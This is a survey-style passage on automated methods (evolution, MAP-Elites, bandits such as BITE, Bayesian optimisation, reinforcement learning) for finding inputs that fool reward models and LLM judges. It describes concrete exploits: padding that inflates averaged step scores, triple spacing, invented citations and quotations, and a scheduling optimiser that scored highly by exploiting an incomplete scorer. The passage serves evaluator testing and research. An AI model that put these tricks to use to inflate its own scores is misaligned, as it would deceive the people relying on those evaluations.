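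Evolution's advantage over independent sampling also depends on how the search budget is measured. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, ran three evolutionary programs on five optimisation tasks. Each new candidate used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as an independent sample, because the prompt had to include earlier programs. With equal token budgets, evolution did better by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three it did better by 23 to 28 per cent, all on one geometry problem where improving a good solution kept producing gains. A failure search often has a different constraint, and if running the evaluator uses most of the budget, it is reasonable to compare methods by the number of candidates they submit.

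One of these optimisation runs accidentally found a flaw in its scorer. The task was to schedule 300 transactions efficiently, but the scorer never checked that the schedule was complete, so the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report that only two of that program's 40 runs found this extreme version of the trick. A tester who picked one of those runs at random would have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, rising to 44 per cent with ten runs. The number of runs also changed which method looked best. On one task, the evolutionary program that came last with a single run came first with 40.

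### Keeping the best failure of each kind

In one of the scheduling runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs were distinct but all used the same exploit, so someone trying to repair the evaluator would learn little from seeing them all rather than just a few. Ordinary selection favours this outcome because variants of a successful exploit also score well and crowd out other programs. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same loss of diversity when language models evolve scientific hypotheses.

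Quality-diversity search prevents this by making candidates compete only with others of the same kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The tester first divides the possible inputs into cells, for example by subject and type of edit. At each step the program picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it and finds the cell the result belongs to. The new candidate takes that cell if the cell is empty or its occupant scores lower. A flattering answer that gains one undeserved mark survives even if a padded answer gains three, because the two are in different cells. The method can also escape local optima, since a mutation of a candidate from one cell can land in another and beat its occupant.

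The tester has to choose the cells in advance, which limits what the search can report. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses MAP-Elites to find prompts that make chatbots misbehave. Its stated limitations include its fixed categories and the grid's cap on the number of prompts kept.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, apply the method to evaluators. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and some rule turns the step scores into one total S between 0 and 1. The search starts from a correct solution x to a school maths problem and edits it into x′, which has a wrong final answer. The severity of the failure is

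max( S(x′) − S(x), 0 )

if the edit really has made the answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. A program checks the final answer against the known one. The grid has 25 cells, from five kinds of edit in five sizes.

When the total was the average of the step scores, the search found failures in one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on about 18 of 107 problems and in 10 of the 25 cells. The largest raised the total by 0.294. Most of them put a wrong answer in the solution and followed it with plausible checking steps. If the solution has k steps with average score r̄, adding m steps with average score ū changes the total by

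m / (k + m) × (ū − r̄)

so adding four fluent steps at 0.9 to four steps at 0.6 raises the total from 0.6 to 0.75. If the total is instead the lowest step score, adding steps can never raise it, and the search found only one failure.

Two other methods filled more of this grid than MAP-Elites did. With 45 evaluations per solution, random edits and a systematic pass through the grid each found failures in 12 cells, and MAP-Elites found them in 10. An ordinary search for the single worst failure found them in only 3, which shows how narrow such a search can be. With only 25 cells, a tester can try them all, so showing that MAP-Elites is useful would require testing it on grids too large for that.

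Even if an evaluator's owner fixes every failure in a nearly full grid, the evaluator may still be far from safe. Shihab and Afrin repaired 96 per cent of the cells in an artificial grid of 576 whose severities they knew, and the worst remaining failure was still 62 per cent as severe as the worst original one. The cells may not explain the failures either. The average was letting almost any innocuous filler hide a bad step, but the search's edits tried to sound convincing, which suggested that the model fell for false assurance. In a control test, padding with no such content also worked, while corrupting the arithmetic or dropping steps without padding never did.

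### Searching for a pattern stated in words

A pattern such as "filler raises the average" is more useful than a list of edited solutions, because it predicts failures on solutions nobody has tried. A search can look for such patterns directly. Each candidate is a description of a feature, such as "ends by offering further help", and the search scores it by comparing how the evaluator judges many answers with and without that feature. Testing a candidate this way takes far more queries than testing a single input, but one odd verdict affects the score less.

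Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search of this kind. Their main target was Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that then topped RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. For an attribute A, they take an answer and have a language model rewrite it as little as possible so that it has the attribute. Call the rewritten answer y₁ and the answer without the attribute y₀. The reward model's bias towards A is the average difference in reward over many questions x,

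R(A) = E[ R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀) ]

and the reference is an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which compares the same two answers,

J(A) = E[ J(x, y₁, y₀) ]

where J is 1 if the judge prefers the answer with the attribute, 0 if it prefers the other, and 0.5 for a tie. The attribute counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model likes it and the judge doesn't.

They used questions written by language models and searched each of 20 topics separately, because a bias may exist in only one kind of conversation. For example, putting an answer into a list raised the reward by 2.30 on average when users asked how to do everyday tasks, but by only 0.02 on a broad mix of questions.

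For each topic the search works like this.

1. Six open language models answer the questions, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model compares answers to the same question and proposes attributes that might explain the scores. The program reverses the scores it shows, so this model looks for what is wrong with the answers that the reward model actually liked best. After merging near-duplicates, the program has 64 attributes.
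3. The program estimates R(A) and J(A) on a small batch of questions, and drops some of the attributes with the lowest R(A) and some of those with the highest J(A).
4. It keeps the 16 remaining attributes closest to the Pareto frontier, explained below.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor. The variations and their parents go back to step 3 with new questions. The fifth round of testing ends with 10 attributes.

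### Selecting on two measures at once

The search looks for attributes with a high R(A) and a low J(A). There is no obvious way to weigh points of reward against a judge's preferences, so the program uses Pareto selection, which doesn't require a weighting. One attribute dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, and the Pareto frontier consists of the attributes that no other attribute dominates. The program takes the frontier first, then the frontier of the remaining attributes, and continues until it has enough. If only part of a frontier fits, it takes the attributes with the highest R(A).

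The oddest bias in the study shows why this helps. One sampled answer about politics happened to contain a typo, which started the following line of descent.

| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

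The reward model penalized typos, and it penalized doubled words even more. A hill climber that looked only at R(A) would have rejected step 1 and never reached step 2. Doubled words could survive because the judge never preferred them, and only another attribute with J(A) = 0 could dominate them. The last step lowered R(A) somewhat but also lowered J(A) a lot, so neither of the final two attributes dominates the other. Each row comes from a batch of only 16 or 32 questions, so part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may be chance.

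### Which candidates survived

The program then tested the final attributes on held-out questions. GPT-5-mini had made all the rewrites during the search, so an apparent bias could come from something else that GPT-5-mini tends to change when it adds the attribute. For validation, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also made rewrites, and Wang and colleagues pooled the results.

They also applied a Bonferroni correction, since each extra attribute tested adds another chance of a false alarm. The correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with 10 attributes an uncorrected p-value must be below 0.005 to pass at 0.05. An attribute had to pass for both the reward model and the judge. The researchers then removed duplicates and anything they didn't consider undesirable, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

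A final test used new questions and a stricter threshold of 0.01, and required the effect to hold for at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten of the 17 candidates were significant for both the reward model and the judge. Three were significant only for the reward model, two only for the judge, and two for neither.

Triple spacing passed easily. It raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriting model, while the judge preferred the spaced-out answer only 2 per cent of the time. But the bias depends heavily on the topic, and was clearly positive in 11 of the 20 topics and clearly negative in seven. In workplace emails, triple spacing lowered the reward by 3.68 points.

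Another of the ten appeared when users asked about plausible events that had never happened. The reward model preferred answers that included an invented quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader bias, so they wrote and tested their own attribute, specific but false details about the event. This attribute raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred answers with it only 16 per cent of the time. The search had found a real bias but described it too narrowly, which is a good reason for people to read the examples behind a reported pattern.

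Some of the other biases are more debatable. When a chatbot declined to endorse a conspiracy theory, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that also suggested seeing a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. The judge usually didn't score these responses higher, but a reasonable person might prefer them.

The published figures also suggest that the search partly overfitted to GPT-5-mini, although that model may simply make stronger edits. Its rewrites produced the largest gain in reward for 12 of the 17 candidates, when about six would be expected if the three rewriting models were interchangeable. For long, multi-sentence bullet points in TikTok ideas, the gain was 6.37 with GPT-5-mini but 0.27 and 0.99 with the others, and this candidate failed the final test for the reward model. A tester who had used only GPT-5-mini would have reported a large bias that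 mostly disappears with the other two models.

### Does the search miss much, and does evolution help?

To see what the first step might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a copy of a reward model. They added a fixed bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as section headers or an opening like "Sure". In a second copy, which stood in for the judge, they subtracted the same amount, and they added random noise to both copies.

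The proposing model often named the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, which suggests that it lists noticeable features whether or not they explain the scores. Its success depended heavily on how common the feature was. It did best when many answers had the feature and many didn't, and it can't be expected to name something that no answer contains. Triple spacing appeared in none of the sampled answers that the researchers checked, so the later rounds of mutation were probably essential to finding it. Each planted condition had only ten trials, and the test covered only the proposal step, so it doesn't give a miss rate for the whole search.

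The researchers also compared evolution with best-of-N, which proposes all its attributes in a single round and keeps the best. They tested two versions of evolution, one with five rounds and four variations per survivor, and another with three rounds and eight variations per survivor. Both versions and best-of-N proposed 320 attributes each. Based on the published settings, the amount of testing was also similar, at roughly 11,300 combinations of attribute and question for the five-round version and 10,200 for each of the others, before duplicates were removed.

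They scored each version by adding up the R(A) of its validated attributes, discounting any attribute that resembled a stronger one already counted. The five-round version did best, then the three-round version, then best-of-N. But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any validated attributes. The result is suggestive and needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because rankings in the optimisation tasks changed considerably between one run and forty.

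### Testing for suspected biases with labelled data

A tester who already suspects a particular bias can test for it without a search. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for biases chosen in advance, mostly on questions with known answers. One of the five was the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues searched.

To test for length bias, they paired each wrong answer to a maths problem with a short correct answer and also with a padded version of that correct answer. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model favoured the padded answers, but several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. The models also chose correct answers less often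 when those answers began with an admission of uncertainty, which lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent.

The researchers tested for sycophancy by having the user suggest a wrong answer, using only questions that a reward model had already answered correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases (31 per cent for the Skywork model). An answer's position in a list also affected all five models, as did how closely its style resembled that of particular language models, although the effect of style was weak on average.

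Fein and colleagues reduced the length, uncertainty and position biases by removing one or a few directions from the model's internal representation. This did not work well for sycophancy, because the same change also made the model less willing to agree with users who were right. They consider the style bias similarly hard to remove. The correction requires access to the model's internals, but a black-box tester could run most of the tests.

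These failures are hard to dispute because the correct answers are known, while the biases Wang and colleagues found depend on the judge's taste. But nobody listing likely biases would have included triple spacing, and many of the conversations in which Wang and colleagues found biases have no known correct answer.

### Inferring patterns from explanations

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose the patterns. This explainer reads two answers that a reward model has scored and states which features might account for the difference in score. Another model then adds each proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. The explainer is trained to prefer explanations that pass, so the reward model's scores help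 improve later proposals. Wang and colleagues' search uses test results to guide the current run but doesn't train the model that proposes patterns.

On one target reward model, this training raised a small explainer's pass rate from 32 to 48 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o. About half of the trained explainer's explanations fail, so testers still have to check them.

The method identified six suspected biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including biases towards padding, repeating the user's details back, unnecessarily firm wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The last does not necessarily contradict Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalise doubt. The two studies tested different reward models, and a confidence range of 80 to 90 per cent sounds more expert than "I'm not entirely sure".

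RewardExplainer's add-and-remove test serves the same purpose as R(A), but the method has no equivalent of J(A). It relies on a language model to pick out the patterns that seem unrelated to answer quality. The test can therefore show that RM-Mistral-7B rewards a pattern, but not that rewarding it is a mistake. Some of the six patterns, such as repeating the user's details, can improve an answer.

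## Bandits and surrogate models for small query budgets

Evolutionary search can use thousands of evaluations, but someone testing a commercial judge may be able to afford only 25. With so few, the main decision at each step is whether to repeat a change that has already raised the score or to try one whose effect is unknown. Committing to a change too early may miss a better one, but exploring for too long leaves no queries for applying the results.

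Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees a description of the current situation, and the best machine may depend on it.

### The LinUCB rule

LinUCB is a standard algorithm for contextual bandits. Yang and colleagues use it to choose edits in the attack on a judge with nine marks. At each round it gives every permitted edit b the score

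xᵀθ̂_b + α √( xᵀ A_b⁻¹ x )

and picks the edit with the highest score.

- x is a list of d numbers describing the question and the current answer.
- θ̂_b is a list of d weights estimated for edit b, so xᵀθ̂_b is the predicted gain in marks.
- A_b is a d × d matrix recording the situations in which the search has already used edit b. It starts as the identity matrix, and each use adds xxᵀ to it.
- The square root measures uncertainty. It is large if the search has rarely used b in situations like x.
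- α is the exploration weight, which sets how much the uncertainty counts.

UCB stands for upper confidence bound, because the score is an optimistic estimate of the edit's gain. After each query, the algorithm computes the reward r, which is the new mark minus the answer's mark before the edit. It then adds rx to a running total v_b and sets θ̂_b = A_b⁻¹v_b.

The rule is easiest to follow in one dimension, with x always equal to 1 and α = 1. An edit used n times with total reward R scores R/(1 + n) + 1/√(1 + n). Suppose the search has tried edit A three times, gaining one mark in total, and has never tried edit B.

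| Edit | Uses | Total reward | Predicted gain | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B, untried | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, after a reward of 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The search tries B first. If B gains nothing, its score falls to 0.71 and the search goes back to A. If B gains a mark, its score rises to 1.21 and the search uses it again. With α below 0.5, the search would have stayed with A and never tested B.

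### Eight edits and five judges

Yang and colleagues presented their program, BITE, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They took its eight edits from earlier work on judges' biases: making the tone cheerful, adding redundant sentences, adding formatting, inserting an emoji, turning the answer into a structured data record, appending an invented book citation, claiming that the answer is popular, and adding an irrelevant aside.

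As in the earlier example, each round edits one of the best answers so far, which BITE picks at random from a pool of at most three. An embedding model, a small language model that gives similar texts similar numbers, turns the question and answer into the list x. LinUCB then uses x to choose the edit. After the judge scores the edited answer, BITE updates the totals for that edit and drops the lowest-scoring answer if the pool now has more than three.

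The embedding model produces 384 numbers, so LinUCB must estimate 384 weights for each edit. But 25 queries allow only about three uses of each edit, and the published algorithm starts from scratch for every question. The answers within a run are also very similar, so x hardly changes. The bandit therefore probably behaves much like the one-dimensional example and learns little about which edit suits which answer.

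The table gives the average gain on two sets of chatbot questions, along with the gain from the best of eight rival attacks.

| Judge | BITE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.01 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 1.49 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 1.23 |

These averages seem to pool marks from 1 to 9 with pairwise verdicts, which have a much narrower scale. In a separate test on Qwen3-235B, BITE gained 2.69 points in marks and 1.42 in pairwise judging. Besides using different search methods, the rival methods could add text that BITE's eight edits don't allow, and five of them made only one attempt.

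Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that follows gradients through the judge's weights. With 600 steps, it did slightly better than BITE on one of three small judges (2.00 against 1.91) and worse on another. It gained nothing on the third because the attack optimises the first words of the judge's reply, and that judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### How much the bandit adds

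The peer-review test compared BITE with two simpler versions to separate the effects of its parts. One version keeps the eight edits but chooses among them at random. The other keeps the pool but has only one edit, which rewrites the answer to be clearer and more helpful.

| Judge | Start | Rewriting only | Random edits | Bandit | Share of the bandit's gain from random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
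| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 | 92% |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 | 86% |

Against DeepSeek-R1, random edits gained 1.64 points and the bandit gained 1.96, so most of the gain came from the edits themselves and from keeping the best results. Even repeated rewriting without any of the eight edits gained 1.17 points. The bandit accounted for a larger share of the gain only against o3-mini, where the total gain was a quarter of a point.

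Results were similar on the chatbot questions, where random edits achieved between 87 and 98 per cent of the bandit's gain, depending on the question set, the type of question and the form of judging. In a direct comparison of final answers, BITE beat or tied with random edits 91 per cent of the time, but ties are common with coarse marks and the average difference was only 0.105 points.

Random choice does well here because there are only eight edits, so 25 rounds will use each about three times. A bandit should help more when the options far outnumber the queries. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined a large collection of crowdsourced texts into instructions for an attacker model, a language model that writes inputs meant to make another model fail. A bandit with a small neural network in place of LinUCB's linear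 model did substantially better than random combination, and its successes were more varied.

Past results can be almost as useful as feedback from the current run. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) allowed five attempts from a fixed library and found that ranking the options by past success was a strong baseline. Feedback helped mostly when a new defence had made the ranking out of date.

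### Were the winning answers really overrated?

BITE's main measure is "best so far", the highest mark any answer has received up to that round. The appendices don't mention having the same judge mark the winning answer again. If a judge sometimes gives the same answer a 7 and sometimes an 8, the best of 25 marks will usually be an 8 even if no edit has any effect. This bias, called the winner's curse, inflates the gains of all the versions that search for 25 rounds, but it distorts comparisons among them less.

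Scores that are high by chance also mislead the search while it runs. BITE reuses an answer's recorded score instead of measuring it again, so an answer that normally gets a 7 but once got an 8 stays in the pool, and edits to it that score a 7 look harmful.

It is also uncertain whether the edited answers still deserved their original marks. Yang and colleagues checked that the edits preserved meaning by having GPT-5 rate the similarity of the texts from −1 to 1. Lengthening scored 1.00 and the invented citation 0.72. They also compared the embeddings of the first and last answers, which had an average similarity of about 0.91. Neither check measures whether an answer got better or worse. An invented citation should lower the mark of an otherwise good answer, in which case the judge's error is larger than the reported gain. The formatting edit has the helper make the text clearer and easier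 to scan, which a fair judge might well reward.

The rewriting results make the second possibility hard to dismiss. A single rewrite for clarity, without any search, raised marks on factual questions by 1.38 points on one question set and 2.17 on the other. Yang and colleagues take these gains as evidence that style sways judges even where only correctness should matter. They may be right, but a rewrite can also make a correct answer more complete or easier to follow. To show how much of the gain is judge error, people would have to mark the answers before and after the edits.

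### Differences between judges

Yang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted changes in each judge's marks from changes in 18 features of style. Longer answers and italics were associated with higher marks from all five judges. Special characters were associated with higher marks from Gemini and Qwen but lower marks from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These are only correlations within the attack runs, and edits often change several features at once, so the regression doesn't establish which features caused the marks to change.

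Answers that gained marks from one judge often failed to do so with another. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest judge to fool with answers optimised for a different judge. Qwen3-235B was hard to fool in this way, although answers optimised for it transferred comparatively well. Differences between the judges could explain the poor transfer, but so could chance. The test counted every attack as fully successful on its original judge and collected a fresh mark only from the new one, so some of the drop might have appeared even if the original judge had marked the answer again.

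Leaderboards sometimes use style control, which estimates how much of a score comes from simple features such as length and headers, and subtracts that part. On one question set, BITE's answers averaged 8.55 before the correction and 8.57 after it, while the original answers went from 6.35 to 6.39. A more flexible correction using all 18 features did no better. Yang and colleagues conclude that BITE exploits subtler biases than these features capture. Another explanation is that part of the gain came from lucky scores or real improvement, which no correction for style would remove.

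Having a language model strip the style from every answer worked much better. BITE's lead over the original answers fell from 2.20 points to 0.38 on one question set and from 2.41 to 0.06 on the other. However, the judge scored the stripped answers afresh, which would also have removed some scores that were high by chance. Stripping also slightly lowered the original answers' scores, and it requires an extra model call for each answer.

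### What the regret bound guarantees

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on BITE's regret. Regret is the total, over all rounds, of the difference between the gain from the best available edit and the gain from the edit the search chose. With T rounds, K edits and d numbers in x, the bound is

R_T = Õ( dK√T + ζdKT )

where ζ measures how far the judge's real behaviour departs from the linear model, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. Dividing by T gives the regret per round. The first term becomes dK/√T, which shrinks as the search goes on. The second becomes ζdK, which never shrinks. If the linear model is wrong, the search can keep choosing poor edits for ever without violating the bound, and nobody expects a language model's marks to be a linear function of an embedding.

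The bound is too loose to be useful for a run of 25 queries, even if the judge is perfectly linear. With d = 384 and K = 8, its first term is 384 × 8 × 5 = 15,360. Marks run from 1 to 9, so even the worst choices lose at most 8 points a round, or 200 over 25 rounds. The evidence for BITE therefore has to come from its experiments.

### Bayesian optimisation

LinUCB learns about each edit separately, so a success with lengthening doesn't change its estimate for formatting. That is reasonable with eight edits but unworkable with a million candidate texts, most of which the search will never submit. Bayesian optimisation assumes that similar inputs produce similar results, so it can use the texts already submitted to predict results for the rest.

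It has two parts. The surrogate is a cheap model, fitted to the queries so far, that predicts the evaluator's output for any new input and also gives the uncertainty of that prediction. The acquisition rule uses both to choose the next query. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which needs a kernel, a function giving the correlation k between the outputs for two inputs. Suppose the surrogate initially expects an error of m, give or take a standard deviation of s, and then observes an error of y on one input. For another input, the prediction becomes

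m + k(y − m), with standard deviation s√(1 − k²).

A common acquisition rule is expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[ max( f(x) − f⁺, 0 ) ]

where f⁺ is the largest error found so far. Results below f⁺ count as zero, so an uncertain candidate can be worth trying even if its prediction is low.

Suppose m = 0 and s = 1, and the search has found one answer that the judge overrates by 2 marks. The search can next test a near copy of that answer, a moderately similar answer or an almost unrelated one.

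| Correlation k | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The rule picks the moderately similar answer because the near copy can't improve much on what the search already has, even though its predicted mark is higher. This calculation assumes that the evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If verdicts vary, adding a noise term to the surrogate lets it attribute part of an unusually high mark to chance.

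### The distance between two texts

The kernel is hard to choose because it isn't obvious how to measure the similarity of two texts for this purpose. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) avoids the general problem by comparing only versions of the same text with some words replaced by near-synonyms. Its kernel is the product of exp(−1/β_i) over the positions i where two versions differ. If every β is 1, the correlation is 0.37 between versions that differ in one word and 0.14 between versions that differ in two. The program estimates each β from the results, so it gradually learns which positions affect the classifier's output.

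They compared it with earlier attacks, using the same replacement words in each comparison. Against a classifier that sorts news stories by topic, the new method succeeded on 77.4 per cent of texts with an average of 217 queries. A greedy method, which ranks the words by importance and replaces them in that order, succeeded on 57.1 per cent with an average of 367. On film reviews, the new method and a population-based search both succeeded every time, but the new method averaged 352 queries and the population-based search averaged 113,343.

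These classifiers returned precise confidence scores, whereas a judge gives coarse scores. Counting differing words also isn't useful when two answers differ in length or make the same point in different words.

Embeddings can compare any two texts, but Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding by Elicitation* that a surrogate with thousands of dimensions learns almost nothing from a few observations. An embedding also captures how texts differ in general, which may have little to do with the score. And if the surrogate picks a promising point in the embedding space, the search still has to find a text that maps to it.

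The method has a language model invent the dimensions to search over. The model reads the texts tried so far and their scores, and proposes a few features that might explain the differences. It then rates each text from 0 to 1 on every feature without seeing the scores. The acquisition rule chooses a target combination of feature values, and the language model writes a text to match. As results come in, the model proposes new features, and the program keeps whichever set best predicts the scores.

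Lin and colleagues used this to improve a chatbot's standing instructions. With 30 evaluations per task, the method had the best overall results of five methods across ten tasks. A failure search could describe answers in the same way, for example by their length, confidence and use of citations. Its data would be much noisier, however, because a judge gives one mark to one answer, while each evaluation in these tasks averaged results from at least 250 questions.

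### Surrogates in red teaming

Red teaming means looking for inputs that make a system misbehave. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches a large pool of messages for ones that make a chatbot reply offensively. The program fits a Gaussian process to sentence embeddings and uses it to choose which messages to try. It penalizes messages that resemble the failures it has already found.

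With 20,000 queries to the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, the surrogate found more failures than random choice in all five pools. In a pool of a million machine-written messages, 10.3 per cent of the surrogate's queries drew offensive replies, compared with 0.8 per cent for random choice. In a pool of messages that people had written to provoke chatbots, the figures were 50.2 and 25.2 per cent.

A much simpler method, submitting the 20,000 most offensive messages, sometimes did better than the surrogate. In one pool of machine-written messages, 41.5 per cent of the messages chosen this way drew offensive replies, compared with 11.4 per cent of those chosen by the surrogate. Adding each message's offensiveness to the surrogate's inputs raised its rate to 52.5 per cent. A tester with a good guess about what causes failures should therefore build it into the search instead of relying on the search to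 find it.

An automatic classifier decided which replies were offensive, so some of these finds may be false positives. Lee and colleagues suggest using a higher threshold or a limited number of human ratings.

### Language models as optimisers

A searcher can also replace the surrogate with a language model that proposes the next input from the past queries and results. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on numerical problems, giving the model only the permitted range and the results so far. It compared three open-weight models with CMA-ES, a classical method that samples candidates from a probability distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Each method had 50 trials per problem. The table gives averages over the three models, and coverage is the share of the search space that a method explored.

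| Problems | Language model wins | CMA-ES wins | Language model coverage | CMA-ES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 functions with many local optima | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 problems from physics | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard problems, two dimensions | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 standard problems, five dimensions | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The language models searched greedily. They tended to move in a nearly straight line from the best point so far, which worked when there were good solutions in many places and failed when the best one was isolated. Telling them to act as a Bayesian optimiser didn't change this. In another test, the researchers gave the models ten random points and asked them to propose five more. The next proposal was always close to the best of the ten.

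Chen and colleagues found that how well a language model searches depends heavily on how it is used. Their October 2026 benchmark covers five kinds of problem, including database settings, chip layout and molecular design. On all five, a model that could write and run its own analysis code between queries beat the same model proposing candidates directly, with the same number of evaluations. It also beat the best numerical method on four.

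A large part of the advantage came from telling the model what the variables meant. On six practical tasks, the average score was 0.595 when the model was given the variables' names and meanings and 0.465 when it wasn't. Giving it a ready-made Bayesian optimiser as a tool did not help on average. When a numerical method took over after the model had made the early choices, the final score was about the same (0.570 against 0.569). The numerical method alone scored 0.475.

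Stronger models have not made the classical methods obsolete. On a smaller set of five tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the best average of seven models, at 0.591. Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process averaged 0.493, better than three of the seven.

None of these tasks involved fooling a judge, but a language model probably knows a good deal about what judges tend to overrate, so it should be good at suggesting the first few edits. Greedy choices are a bigger danger later, when one score that is high by chance could lead the search to spend its remaining queries on that edit.

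### Comparing methods on the same edits

A new search method can look better because it has more edits to choose from. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) separates the search space (the permitted replacements and the limits on their use) from the search method. It cites an earlier study which found that published attacks often changed both at once. For example, one well-known attack used a different test of similarity in meaning from the attack it claimed to beat. A looser test accepts more altered texts, which raises the success rate even if the search is no better.

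Maheshwary and colleagues used 75 per cent fewer queries than earlier attacks on the same search space, and lost less than 2 per cent in success rate. Their method groups similar versions of a text and submits one from each group. It also uses a separate model, trained on other data, to estimate which words matter. That model requires no queries to the target, but a rival attack without one is at a disadvantage.

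Query counts can also leave out some of the computation a search needs. In the chatbot study by Lee and colleagues, two rival methods first needed the chatbot's replies to the entire pool. For the pool of a million messages, that meant 1,020,000 queries, compared with 20,000 for the surrogate. Lin and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, count only evaluations of the target and leave out the language-model calls that choose what to evaluate. That is reasonable when each evaluation runs hundreds of test questions, but less so for a judge, where writing a new answer may take as much computation as grading it.

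BITE's count of 25 queries excludes the one that scores the initial answer before the search begins, which brings the total to 26. In pairwise judging, Yang and colleagues run every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, so 25 rounds require at least 50 calls to the judge, plus 25 to the helper model.

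## Training a model to write failure inputs

Most of the searches described so far start from scratch with each new input. BITE, for example, uses 25 queries to raise the score of one answer and carries nothing over to the next. A searcher can instead train an attacker model to write the inputs, so that each success improves later inputs.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The attacker writes an input y, the evaluator returns a verdict, and a program converts the verdict into a number R(y), the reward. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-reward inputs more likely. If π(y) is the probability that the attacker writes y, the average reward rises fastest in the direction

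E[ R(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the attacker's weights. The evaluator enters this formula only through the number R(y), so nobody has to differentiate it. It can sit behind an API, round its marks or run ordinary code. The searcher needs the weights of the attacker only, and the attacker can be a small open model.

### Expensive training, cheap inputs

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker model against an LLM judge that they could reach only through an API. The attacker reads a question and writes instructions for a chatbot. The judge then marks the chatbot's answer from 1 to 10, and the attacker receives that mark as its reward. On new questions, the instructions raised the smallest chatbot's average mark from 7.29 to 7.93.

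People who rated that chatbot's answers without knowing which came from the attack gave averages of 6.22 and 6.24. Across three chatbots, accuracy on maths and reasoning questions fell from 45.9 to 44.2 per cent. The higher marks therefore seem to be almost entirely the judge's error. The BITE experiments could not establish this. The winner's curse isn't a problem here, because the judge marked fresh answers in five separate runs.

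After training, the attacker no longer needs to query the judge. Its instructions also added 0.3 to 0.5 points to the scores given by three judges not used in training. An earlier method, which searches word by word for a single phrase to add to every answer, would have needed about 4 billion judge calls on the same training questions.

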